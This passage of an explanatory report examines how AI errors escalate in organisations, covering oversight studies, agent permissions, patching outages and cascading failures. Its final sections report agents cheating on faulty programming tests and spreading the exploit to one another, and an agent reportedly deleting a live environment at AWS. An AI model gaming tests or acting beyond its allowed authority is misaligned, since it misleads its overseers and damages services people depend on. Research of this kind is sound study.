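| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back hard braking for one second |
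| 0.2 seconds | The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Its engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to deal with the danger during that second, but the car did not warn her. When the alert sounded, the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 39 miles per hour. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever its software was driving.

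The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes of the crash. Uber had originally put two people in each test car, but removed the second a few months before the crash. The remaining driver had to watch a car that nearly always drove correctly, and Bainbridge said people cannot keep up that kind of watching. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage, so Uber was poorly placed to notice that one of them had stopped paying attention.

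The driver broke the rules, and a more careful driver might have saved Herzberg's life. But Uber's safety case relied on every driver staying alert on every shift, and the company did little to check whether they did. After the crash, it put a second person back in the cars and began monitoring drivers in real time.

### Are people and AI better together?

Single cases and experiments with planted errors can make oversight look worse than it is on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23).

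Much depended on who was better at the start. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate at two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
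| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. In the hotel task, people evidently overruled the AI too often when it was right. The same kind of error raised the break-even catch rate to 75 percent in the earlier example.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the AI in them predates today's models. Human involvement lowered performance when the AI was better than the human, and a more capable AI will be better more often. This doesn't justify removing the supervisor, because the experiments measured average performance, and one disastrous error that a supervisor prevents may matter more than several small ones that the supervisor adds.

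Newer evidence has not settled whether language models make clinicians more accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025, and only two of them could be pooled for accuracy. Clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether the models helped or hurt. Scores that combined diagnosis and management improved by 4.9 percentage points, again in two studies, but the predicted range for a new setting runs from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were still about 26 to 36 percent.

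### When oversight works

Most of these experiments gave the supervisor little chance to learn, which is a fair objection from people who think oversight can work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reviewed all 74 papers behind Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions had turned out right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave such feedback, but those studies may also have differed from the others in ways that explain the result.

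Feedback may also explain why research on AI explanations is inconsistent. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. In the reanalysis, human-AI teams that received explanations did better than either party alone if participants also got feedback, and worse if they didn't. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, unless the reader has learned from past cases which explanations to distrust. Some explanations may help even without feedback. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a vignette study, found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

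It is less clear whether supervisors should form their own view before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. But HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reports that, in an analysis of 52 clinical studies, gains were larger when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. These findings can both be true, because if the AI is usually right, deferring to it raises average accuracy but lets its few errors through more easily. A hospital that wants a supervisor mainly to catch those errors has more reason to ask for an independent judgement first, though this will probably take more of the supervisor's time.

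Supervisors also need practice. Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the process by hand briefly during each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Supervisors need this practice more as the AI improves, because when they rarely have to intervene, they get almost no practice on the job.

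Finally, an organisation has to know its catch rate, the share of AI errors its supervisors catch. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring which recommendations operators accept and looking for unusual patterns. If an AI has a 2 percent error rate, a reviewer who accepts all of 1,000 recommendations has probably missed about 20 errors. Planting known errors in the work would measure the catch rate more directly and give supervisors something to find. But Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone artificially makes it fail more often. Planted errors are therefore better suited to a simulator or a test set than to live work, although people may be more alert than usual when they know they are being tested.

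## What happens when AI acts, or produces changes, faster than people can check?

A supervisor can stop an AI error only if they see it before it does harm. If an agent deletes a live database, customers lose the service before anyone reads the log. Supervisors can also miss errors from an AI tool that only proposes changes, if it proposes more than they have time to read. The amount of harm also depends on what the organisation has authorised the agent to do.

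### Permissions, second approvals and blast radius

Computer systems use permissions to control who can do what. An administrator sets up a role, such as one that can read billing records or one that can delete servers, and gives it to a person or a program. An engineer who starts an agent may let it use the engineer's own role. The agent can then do anything the engineer has permission to do, including things the engineer would never think of doing.

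The risk from an agent's actions depends on how much damage they can do, known as their blast radius, as well as how often they go wrong. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, so it makes a mistake every five days on average. If its role covers only a test copy of a service, a mistake might cost $100 in staff time, or $20 a day on average. If its role covers the live service, a mistake might cost $100,000, or $20,000 a day. To get back to $20 without changing the role, the developers would have to make the agent a thousand times more reliable. Narrowing the role is usually much easier, though the agent may then be unable to do some of the work the company wanted it for.

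Many organisations also require a second person to approve any change to production. If two people each miss one dangerous change in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one in 100 gets past both. If the second person mostly trusts the first, the figure is closer to one in ten.

Agents can weaken the rule that someone other than the author must approve a change, even if nobody rewrites the rule. Normally, the rule means that two people have thought about the change, the engineer who wrote it and the colleague who approved it. When an agent writes the change and the engineer who started the agent approves it, only one person has thought about it.

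### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, a small outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, led to a public dispute about the authority of Kiro, an AI coding agent Amazon launched that July. Kiro turns a user's instructions into a detailed specification, then into working code, documents and tests.

The failure affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see and manage their spending on Amazon's cloud. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), which draws on press reports and Amazon's reply, the interruption happened around the middle of the month and lasted about 13 hours. It affected one region in mainland China.

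The Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the incident, that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". An environment is the servers, settings and data that software needs to run. Deleting and rebuilding a test environment is often a sensible way to repair it, because no customer depends on it. Doing the same in production makes the service unavailable until the rebuild is finished.

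Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption and that its computing, storage and database services had kept running. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless a user configures it differently.

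If the Financial Times's sources are right about the deletion, that default means either somebody had configured Kiro to act without approval or somebody approved the deletion. Amazon did not say which in its replies.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon did not describe the earlier rule, but it is fairly safe to infer from the change that in December an engineer could get such access, or give it to an agent, without a colleague's approval.

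The two accounts differ over whom to blame, but in both, the weakness was that the agent had authority nobody had deliberately decided to give it. In the newspaper's account, an agent was able to delete a live environment and nobody stopped it. In Amazon's, a role gave its holder more access than the company intended.

A person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same outage, as Amazon says. But a script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that command, whereas an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and so is more likely to use a permission that everyone had forgotten. A role that was slightly too broad for years without causing trouble can therefore become dangerous when an agent starts working under it. We can't tell from one incident how much more dangerous it becomes. The AI Incident Database lists AI as the main cause, but a machine assigned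 that label, so it adds no evidence beyond the press reports.

The harm was small mainly because the failure affected Cost Explorer, a tool that helps customers understand their bills, in only one of Amazon's 39 regions. The same mistake in a service that other services depend on would have been far more serious. When Amazon explained the March 2026 incident, in which an engineer followed outdated AI advice, it also pointed to systems that let one user's error affect too much.

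### Safer changes, more failures

Narrow permissions limit the damage from each bad change, but not the number of bad changes. Suppose a software team makes 100 changes a month and 5 percent of them fail. If the team makes 250 changes a month with AI and the failure rate falls to 4 percent, the number of failed changes still rises from 5 to 10 a month.

| Situation | Changes a month | Share that fail | Failures a month |
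|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| With AI | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| With AI, at the break-even rate | 250 | 2% | 5 |

Each change is safer than before, yet the number of failures has doubled. To keep it at five, the failure rate has to fall by the same factor as the number of changes rises:

Break-even failure rate = old failure rate × (old number of changes / new number of changes)

Here that is 5% × (100 / 250) = 2%. A manager who watches only the failure rate will see it improve from 5% to 4%, while on-call staff get twice as many calls at night.

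Ten failures a month aren't necessarily worse than five. If each of the original five took four hours to repair, the service was disrupted for 20 hours a month. If AI also helps engineers repair failures in two hours, ten failures take the same 20 hours. The extra 150 changes may also have fixed old faults that would have caused other failures. Neither benefit helps much if a single failure can do permanent damage, such as losing customers' records or sending a payment twice.

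### When reviewers fall behind

The calculation above assumes that every change still gets a proper check. Suppose reviewers can clear 10 changes a day and 12 arrive. The backlog grows by two a day, so after 50 working days 100 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait 10 days for review. After 100 working days, the backlog is 200 changes and the wait is 20 days. Both keep growing for as long as changes arrive faster than reviewers can clear them.

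If AI increases the number of changes to check, the organisation can add reviewers or limit how many changes it sends them. If it does neither, reviewers have to spend less time on each change. A reviewer who checks ten changes in an eight-hour day can spend 48 minutes on each, but at 25 changes a day that falls to about 19 minutes.

Shallower review raises the failure rate. Suppose one change in ten contains a serious fault, and reviewers who spend 48 minutes on each change catch half of the faulty ones. Out of 100 changes, five faulty ones get through. If the reviewers spend 40 minutes on each change, they clear 120 in the same total time, 12 of them faulty. If they now catch only 40 percent of the faulty ones, about seven get through. The failure rate has risen from 5 to 6 percent, even though the AI's work is no worse. A team could miss this for a while because the backlog has disappeared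 and everything seems to be going well.

Delay also has a cost. Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, explains it with Little's law, a result that the operations researcher John Little published in 1961:

Average time in the system = average number of unfinished changes / average number finished per week

A team that has 20 unfinished changes and finishes 10 a week takes an average of two weeks to finish each one. If AI lets the team work on 40 at once but it still finishes 10 a week, each takes an average of four weeks. Little's law, which gives these averages, applies to a stable system, where about as many changes leave as arrive. It doesn't apply to a queue with 12 arrivals for every 10 reviews, because the wait keeps growing and has no long-run average.

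Delays in checking changes to software can add risk. The software keeps changing in the meantime, so a change that worked when its author tested it may conflict with a newer one. If a change fixes a security flaw, attackers can exploit the flaw until the fix is applied.

### Evidence from software teams

Software teams were among the first to have this problem on a large scale. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). At least 90 percent of them used AI at work, and more than 80 percent thought it had made them more productive, but 30 percent had little or no trust in AI-generated code.

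DORA compared respondents' use of AI with the throughput and instability of their teams' software releases. Throughput is how much change a team can get into production, which DORA judges by how often the team releases, how long a change takes to reach production, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. Instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair (the change fail rate) and the share that are unplanned and happen because of an incident in production (the rework rate).

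In DORA's 2025 survey, more AI use was associated with both higher throughput and higher instability. DORA measures instability as a share of changes, so higher instability means that a larger share of changes causes problems. This is worse than the earlier example, in which each change became safer. If a team goes from 100 changes to 250 and its failure rate rises from 5 to 6 percent, it has 15 failures instead of five. In the 2024 survey, AI use was associated with lower throughput and higher instability, so only the link with throughput had reversed by 2025.

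In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) attribute the instability to a growing volume of changes passing through teams that lack strong automated testing, mature version control (which records every change and lets engineers undo it) and fast feedback. They also found that teams held back by tightly coupled systems and slow processes saw "little or no benefit" from AI. In tightly coupled software, one team can't test or release its part without the others, so a team that writes code faster mostly waits longer to test or release it.

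The report's foreword describes a trial of AI coding tools at the sportswear company Adidas, which has nearly a thousand developers. Teams with loosely coupled software and fast feedback became 20 to 30 percent more productive. Teams tied to the company's central planning software gained little or nothing. Adidas measured productivity partly by counting the changes developers submitted, so the result is about pace and doesn't show whether the software became more or less reliable.

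Gene Kim, who wrote the foreword, argues that when AI speeds up development, the people and tests that control it must speed up too. He cites the Nyquist stability criterion, which he takes to mean that any control system must run at least twice as fast as the thing it controls. He misstates the criterion, apparently confusing it with Nyquist's work on how often to sample a signal. His practical advice doesn't depend on the criterion, because a team that learns a change was bad only after building ten more on top of it has to check all ten.

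Respondents described their own teams, and a survey taken at one time can't establish that AI caused the instability. Teams with new, fast-changing products may use more AI and also break things more often. Google sells AI tools for programmers, so the reported productivity gains call for some caution, but the reported instability is more credible because it runs against Google's interest.

More recent data suggest that part of the problem was temporary. CircleCI, which sells automated testing services, reported in its newsletter, Confident Commit, on more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026, each of which builds and tests a software change. Developers normally work on a separate copy of the software, called a feature branch, and later merge their changes into the main branch, the shared version from which the company releases.

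At the start of 2026, AI-generated code was overwhelming many teams with oversized changes and broken builds. By August, the success rate of main-branch workflows had recovered from a five-year low. Developers were also repairing a broken main branch sooner, even though they were running more checks.

Less of the extra work was reaching the main branch. Since the first quarter, the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had grown by 40 percent, compared with 17 percent for the main branch. The median main-branch workflow still ran only about 1.7 times a day. This looks like a growing queue, and CircleCI interprets it as one. But some of the extra branches may be harmless experiments that developers never meant to finish, since AI makes it easy to try three solutions and throw two away.

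CircleCI sells the kind of testing it recommends, and its data cover only its own customers. A successful workflow means a change passed its automated tests, while DORA's change fail rate measures what happens after release. A change can pass every test and still bring down a service, so the recovery doesn't show that production systems became more stable. The recovery is still good evidence that teams can adapt to a higher pace and that DORA's 2025 figures may no longer describe them.

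### The outages of November 2026

AI can also speed up change in an organisation where it writes no code. When an AI tool finds a security flaw, somebody has to install a repair, called a patch, which changes a working system. Advanced models now find these flaws very quickly. Defenders use these models to look for flaws in their own systems, and they know that attackers have similar tools.

In mid-November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within a week. On Monday 16 November, a fault at JPMorgan Chase left customers struggling to access their money. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. On Tuesday, the internal network that National Security Agency staff use for classified information, NSANet, went down, a defence official told AP (*Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026).

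A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked both the NSA outage and the bank outages to the botched installation of patches for flaws that AI had uncovered (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*).

Other evidence points the same way, but it varies in quality.

- Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, publicly blamed real-time patching prompted by AI for the recent glitches at banks, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*.
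- Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress the same explanation in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays their account, in which the patches temporarily overwhelmed the systems.
- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems around the same time. He was talking about the outages in general.

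The NSA mentioned neither AI nor patches. Its public statement described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". JPMorgan Chase referred only to a technical issue. These descriptions are compatible with Warner's account, since installing patches is routine maintenance, but they don't confirm it.

The evidence for the link is strongest for the banks, where a chief executive has acknowledged it, and weaker for the NSA, where it rests on secondhand reports. Even the banks' explanation deserves some caution without a technical account of which patch broke which system, because a bank looks better if it broke something while protecting its customers than if it botched an ordinary upgrade.

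The explanation also doesn't fit every outage that week. Microsoft traced the failure of its office software to a bug from a July update. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked AI to that failure or to the halt in US flights on 13 November.

### How much patching is there?

Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Suppose each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something at a particular bank. The bank could then expect a breakage about every six months at 170 fixes a month, and more than one a month at 1,400. To keep breakages to one every six months at the higher number, the chance per fix would have to fall to about one in 8,000. The real figures will differ, because Microsoft bundles many fixes together and no bank uses every product.

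When engineers install many patches at once, they can test each one alone and still miss a fault that appears only when two of them are present. Ten patches form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. The patches in most pairs don't affect each other, but engineers can't test every pair to find the exceptions.

Repairs also take longer when a system fails after many patches, because engineers don't immediately know which one to remove. If one of 50 patches is responsible, they need about six rounds of removing half the remaining suspects to find it. Each patch they remove during the search reopens a security flaw.

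Banks have hired people to cope. Forlini cites a CNBC report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They joined 3,000 of the bank's own staff on the task.

*'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that researchers and companies across the industry published 89,849 software flaws between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The records don't show whether AI found a flaw, so nobody can work out AI's share from these counts. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks such flaws, thinks AI is behind most of what VulnCheck is seeing.

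The number of flaws that need urgent patching has grown much less. The recount found little increase in flaws that attackers were already using or were very likely to use, which affects whether organisations had to rush.

### Bad implementation or a necessary phase?

Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, calls the outages "a failure of implementation". An AI tool can find a flaw in seconds but have no information about what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Jeff Collins of the technology company WanAware similarly blames the outages on AI finding flaws faster than people can test and install the repairs. Both men think the outages were avoidable.

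Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagrees. He accepts that his field is applying more fixes than it can fully test, but regards this as a phase organisations have to go through. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak, then fall as companies repair the underlying problems. He compares the phase to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is much better than letting the bridge collapse.

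His comparison is fair about the stakes. Suppose installing a patch without testing it first adds a 2 percent chance of an outage that costs a bank $5 million, or $100,000 on average. Waiting two weeks to test it adds a 0.1 percent chance of a break-in that costs $500 million, or $500,000 on average. The bank should install the patch at once, even though doing so will sometimes cause an outage. If the chance of a break-in during those two weeks is only 0.01 percent, waiting costs $50,000 on average and is the better choice.

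So the disagreement depends largely on how soon attackers use a flaw. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A bank that has 80 days can easily spend two weeks on testing, but half of the flaws were attacked sooner. The security company CrowdStrike also found that when attackers used publicly released attack code, 88 percent of the attacks came within 48 hours of its release, so two weeks is far too long for a flaw with public attack code.

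These figures support patching a few flaws very quickly and testing the remaining patches properly. To the extent that organisations rushed in every patch at once, as one congressional official described, Shah is probably right that some of the outages were avoidable. But AI may help attackers exploit flaws they used to ignore, in which case past attacks would be a poor guide to which patches can wait.

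In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) advised organisations to patch faster and to limit unnecessary access to their systems, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Limiting access can give organisations some time to test patches, because a flaw is harder to exploit in a system that attackers can't reach.

Steinhauer's expectation of a peak depends on companies removing flaws faster than they add them. That is plausible for old software that rarely changes, since each repair leaves one fewer flaw to find. It is less certain for software that teams are rewriting much faster with AI, because every change can introduce new flaws. When a road department closes a bridge, it chooses the day and posts a detour, but the banks' customers had no such warning.

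## How does one AI error become a system-wide failure?

An error in one AI component can set off a chain of further steps that causes harm elsewhere. If many sites use the same component, they can all fail at once. AI components can also react to one another, or copy one another's behaviour, until the group does something nobody designed it to do.

### A cascade through linked steps

In this invented example, hospitals A, B and C each use 1,000 bags of intravenous fluid a week, and a regional warehouse receives 3,000 bags a week to supply them. At each hospital, an AI component forecasts the coming week's use and software turns the forecast into an order. One weekend, hospital A moves its records to a new system, which counts the previous week's use twice.

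| Step | What happens | What would have stopped it there |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Hospital A's component predicts 2,000 bags instead of 1,000 | A comparison with the number of bags staff actually used |
| Order | The software orders 2,000 bags without asking anyone | A buyer who has to approve unusually large orders |
| Delivery | The warehouse fills A's order first, which leaves 1,000 bags for B and C | A reserve of 1,000 bags |
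| Shortage | B and C get 500 bags each and postpone operations | A phone call to hospital A, which has 1,000 bags too many |
| Reaction | B's and C's software orders 1,500 bags each for the next week | A planner who knows the shortage was a mistake |

The hospitals needed 3,000 bags and the warehouse had 3,000, yet patients had to wait at two hospitals whose own AI was working properly. The error can grow further if the warehouse also forecasts demand automatically, because it may treat the larger orders as a real increase in demand and buy up stock that other regions need. Supply-chain researchers call this growth the bullwhip effect.

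The reserve protects against small errors and the buyer against large ones. If A's forecast were 10 percent too high, no buyer would question an order for 1,100 bags, but a small reserve would cover the error. If the forecast were ten times too high, no affordable reserve would be enough, but almost any buyer would stop the order. A hospital group may cut both when it adopts AI forecasting, because the software saves money partly by letting the group hold less stock and employ fewer buyers. The forecasts may then be wrong less often, but each wrong one does more damage because the steps are more tightly coupled.

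Agents can form similar chains. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) point out that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors can grow as they pass between agents and become hard to trace. Their model of how such risks interact is conceptual, and they leave testing it to future research.

The best-known fast failure of this kind involved ordinary automation, not AI. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new code switched on an old program, which kept sending orders to the market because it did not register that customers' orders had already been filled. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system sent more than 4 million orders while processing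 212 customer orders.

People had two chances to limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading had begun, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old program there too.

### The same fault in many places

Suppose ten hospitals each have an AI component that fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Now suppose that a tenth of each hospital's failures come from a model all ten share, and that a fault in it affects all of them at once. Each hospital still fails on about 1 percent of days, but:

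Chance that all ten fail together ≈ 10% × 1% = 0.1%

That is one day in 1,000.

| | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 days, adding up all ten hospitals | 100 | 100 |
| Days with at least one failure, out of 1,000 | 96 | 87 |
| Three or more hospitals fail on the same day | Once in 24 years | Once in 2.5 years |
| All ten fail on the same day | Practically never | Once in 2.7 years |

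Neither a manager at one hospital nor a regulator who inspects the hospitals one at a time can see this difference, because the local failure rate is the same in both columns.

The difference matters more the more the hospitals rely on one another. If each failure costs $10,000 in overtime and affects nobody else, the average cost is the same in both columns. If the hospitals take in one another's patients, and the region can cope with two failures in a day but not three, then days with too many failures become more than nine times as common.

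In the example, a shared fault affects every site, but in practice a shared model might misread images from one make of scanner and fail only at the hospitals that own it. A fault can also affect more hospitals than expected if they buy products from different companies that all rely on the same underlying model.

### Shared suppliers in finance

Financial regulators have studied this problem more than most, because banks lend to one another and trade in the same markets. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists dependence on a few suppliers among the main weaknesses that AI could worsen. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, also notes that some large technology companies now sell both the AI models and the computing power needed to run them.

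A survey of UK financial firms shows how concentrated the supply is. The figure in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) comes from this survey, run by the country's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. A Chinese news report on the same survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms described. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood their outside AI systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

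Many financial firms also rely on the same few AI suppliers. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 percent of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57 percent from Google and 35 percent from Anthropic. These shares add up to well over 100 percent, so many firms use more than one supplier. A second supplier helps if a firm can switch to Google's model when OpenAI's fails. But a firm that uses one model to screen payments and another to detect fraud may have no backup for either, and a failure of either model could disrupt its operations.

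Sharing a cloud supplier and sharing a model carry different risks. When a cloud supplier has an outage, its customers lose service at the same time and the failure is obvious. If a shared model underestimates the risk of a certain kind of loan, many banks may make the same bad loans for years without any system going down. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in models could lead firms to misprice credit in this way. Firms can share a risk even when they use the technology for different purposes, according to European Central Bank research described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

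None of these surveys measures the share of failures that several sites have in common, which mattered most in the hospital example. Two banks using the same model can make different mistakes because their data and instructions differ. The survey figures show that many firms could fail together, but they can't be used to estimate how often that will happen.

### AI components that react to one another

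AI components can cause trouble together even if they come from different suppliers and each works as intended. For example, ten investment funds might use agents that sell when a share price has fallen by a set amount. The first sells at a fall of 5 percent, the second at 6 percent, and so on up to 14 percent, and each sale pushes the price down another percentage point. A fall of 5 percent makes the first agent sell, which takes the fall to 6 percent and triggers the second. By the time all ten have sold, the price is down 15 percent. If the funds had set their limits two points apart, at 5, 7, 9 percent and so on, the selling would have stopped after the first sale.

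Simple automatic sell orders can do the same thing. AI may make the problem worse if many agents learn similar limits from similar data, or act too quickly for anyone to step in. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a November 2026 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that autonomous agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent does what its owner wants. The Bank is studying this risk in simulated markets where AI agents manage portfolios.

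Agents currently have little such freedom. In the October 2026 survey by the UK regulators, 80 percent of firms used agents to support decisions that people controlled, but only 2 percent had deployed agents with broad autonomy. According to the 凤凰网 report, fewer than one in ten firms expected agents to carry out trades within a year, and JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs don't let AI make trading decisions by itself.

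### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, meaning that the design and main analysis were fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the test, for example by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

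In the largest experiment, Vaid set up 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked for five rounds and could see the code six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 percent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

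Cheating neighbours were not assigned at random in the later rounds, so the gap between 44 and 2 percent may partly reflect other differences. Vaid got firmer evidence from an experiment in which he controlled what each agent saw. He gave agents a record of their teammates' work and varied how many of the cheats in it were labelled "accepted".

| OpenAI model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
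|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped, and held cheating in the networks to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. But warnings were much less effective once the record showed a cheat as accepted. In one experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat was labeled accepted, compared with 20 percent when it had no label.

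Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may be very different in other kinds of work. Cheats can also arise without being planted. At Google DeepMind, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), one of a hundred agents working on 71 open problems found a way to exploit the evaluation system. Other agents adopted it through a shared library of successful submissions, and later through direct messages. Some agents objected, but nobody was actively monitoring their channel for complaints.

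An operational system with a shared record of finished work could have the same weakness. If a maintenance agent closes a job without doing the inspection and the software marks it complete, other agents that check the record will find an example of an approved shortcut.

### Is one AI an independent check on another?

Organisations that can't hire enough reviewers may use a second AI to check the first one's work. This is cheap and fast, but it protects less than it seems to if both AIs make the same mistakes.

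Two independent checkers who each miss one error in ten together let only one in 100 through. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and 20 of them come from a misunderstanding it shares with both checkers, so the checkers never catch those. The first checker leaves 20 + (10% of 80) = 28 errors, and the second leaves about 21. A third or fourth checker of the same kind would hardly help.

Two AI components may make the same mistake because they use the same model, were trained on the same data or consulted the same document. An outdated wiki page, like the one behind Amazon's incident, would mislead an AI reviewer as easily as an AI adviser. Buying the reviewer from another vendor may not solve this. Participants in a workshop recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) thought that similar models could make correlated errors even across vendors. Anderson,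 in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, raises the related possibility of copies of a model misbehaving in the same way at the same time.

AI checkers can catch some problems very well, even in work produced by the same model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a language model highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming tests. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents whose work it read. The reviewer could probably recognise the cheats because they were visible in the code and broke a stated rule. A false belief about how a pump works is harder for the same model to catch, because the wrong answer looks right to both author and reviewer.

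Cheating may still spread even when a good reviewer rejects it. Of the 172 agents that saw the rejected cheats in the record, 59 cheated too. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would prevent this.

To find out how independent a checking model is, an organisation can measure how many of the authoring model's real mistakes it catches. A test that uses errors people invented may overstate the checker's independence, because the two models are less likely to share those errors.

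### Do shared systems also recover faster?

The main argument for shared systems is that they spread repairs as well as faults. If ten hospitals share one model, the first to notice a problem can warn the rest, and the supplier can correct it everywhere at once. With ten different models, each hospital's team has to find and fix a separate set of faults.

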